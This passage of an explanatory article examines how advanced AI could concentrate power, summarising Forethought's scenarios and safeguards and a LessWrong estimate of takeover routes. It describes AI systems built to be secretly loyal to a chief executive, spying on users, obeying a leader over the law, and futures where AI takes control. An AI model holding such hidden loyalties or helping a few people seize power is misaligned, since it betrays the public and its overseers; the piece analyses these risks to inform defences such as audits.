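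- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody has settled which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive replaces researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models build later ones, until some of them run military equipment.
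- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials are the only people who can use the best AI for designing weapons, hacking or planning political strategy.

Recursive self-improvement makes the last two more dangerous. It widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders can do, and removes human researchers who might have spotted a secret instruction or told a journalist about it. Forethought thinks the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, but still serious when several companies are level.

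Wide distribution is only a partial defence. It ends a chief executive's exclusive access to a capable agent, but if the model is secretly loyal to the chief executive, giving it to a billion people means it could spy on all of them. Forethought wants independent auditors to search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and wants security that protects against a developer's own senior executives. It also wants developers to share their best capabilities with several independent parties, which could include rival laboratories, courts and legislators. This safeguard doesn't require giving the model to everyone.

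Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Each member of Amodei's coalition could adopt these rules, but the coalition could hardly force the United States to do so.

In November 2026, LessWrong contributor nonplus (2026) estimated in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and researchers solving alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. If there were a 60% chance of both, the overall chance would be about 14%. The other 40% isn't necessarily safer, since it includes futures in which AI systems take control.

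Routes involving only the leaders of AI companies account for about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk. The figure is low mainly because officials would probably notice a company in their own country growing too strong and could use the state's powers against it, though a secret lead in algorithms would be harder to notice. Routes involving presidents, prime ministers or dictators account for more than half of the total risk. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy gains the lead in AI, which is what Amodei fears most, or the leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company.

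The second of these is awkward for both Amodei and Zuckerberg. Amodei wants the leading developers to work closely with democratic governments, and Zuckerberg would give the US government unfinished models and the engineers to use them. Either arrangement would reduce the separation between company and government that the 8% figure depends on.

These numbers rest heavily on judgement. The contributor combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges for the results. No country has ever lived through such a takeover, so there is no record of how often one happens. Another careful person could reasonably halve the 23% or double it. The ranking of the routes is somewhat more informative, because it follows from a reason people can examine, which is that governments, unlike companies, already have armies.
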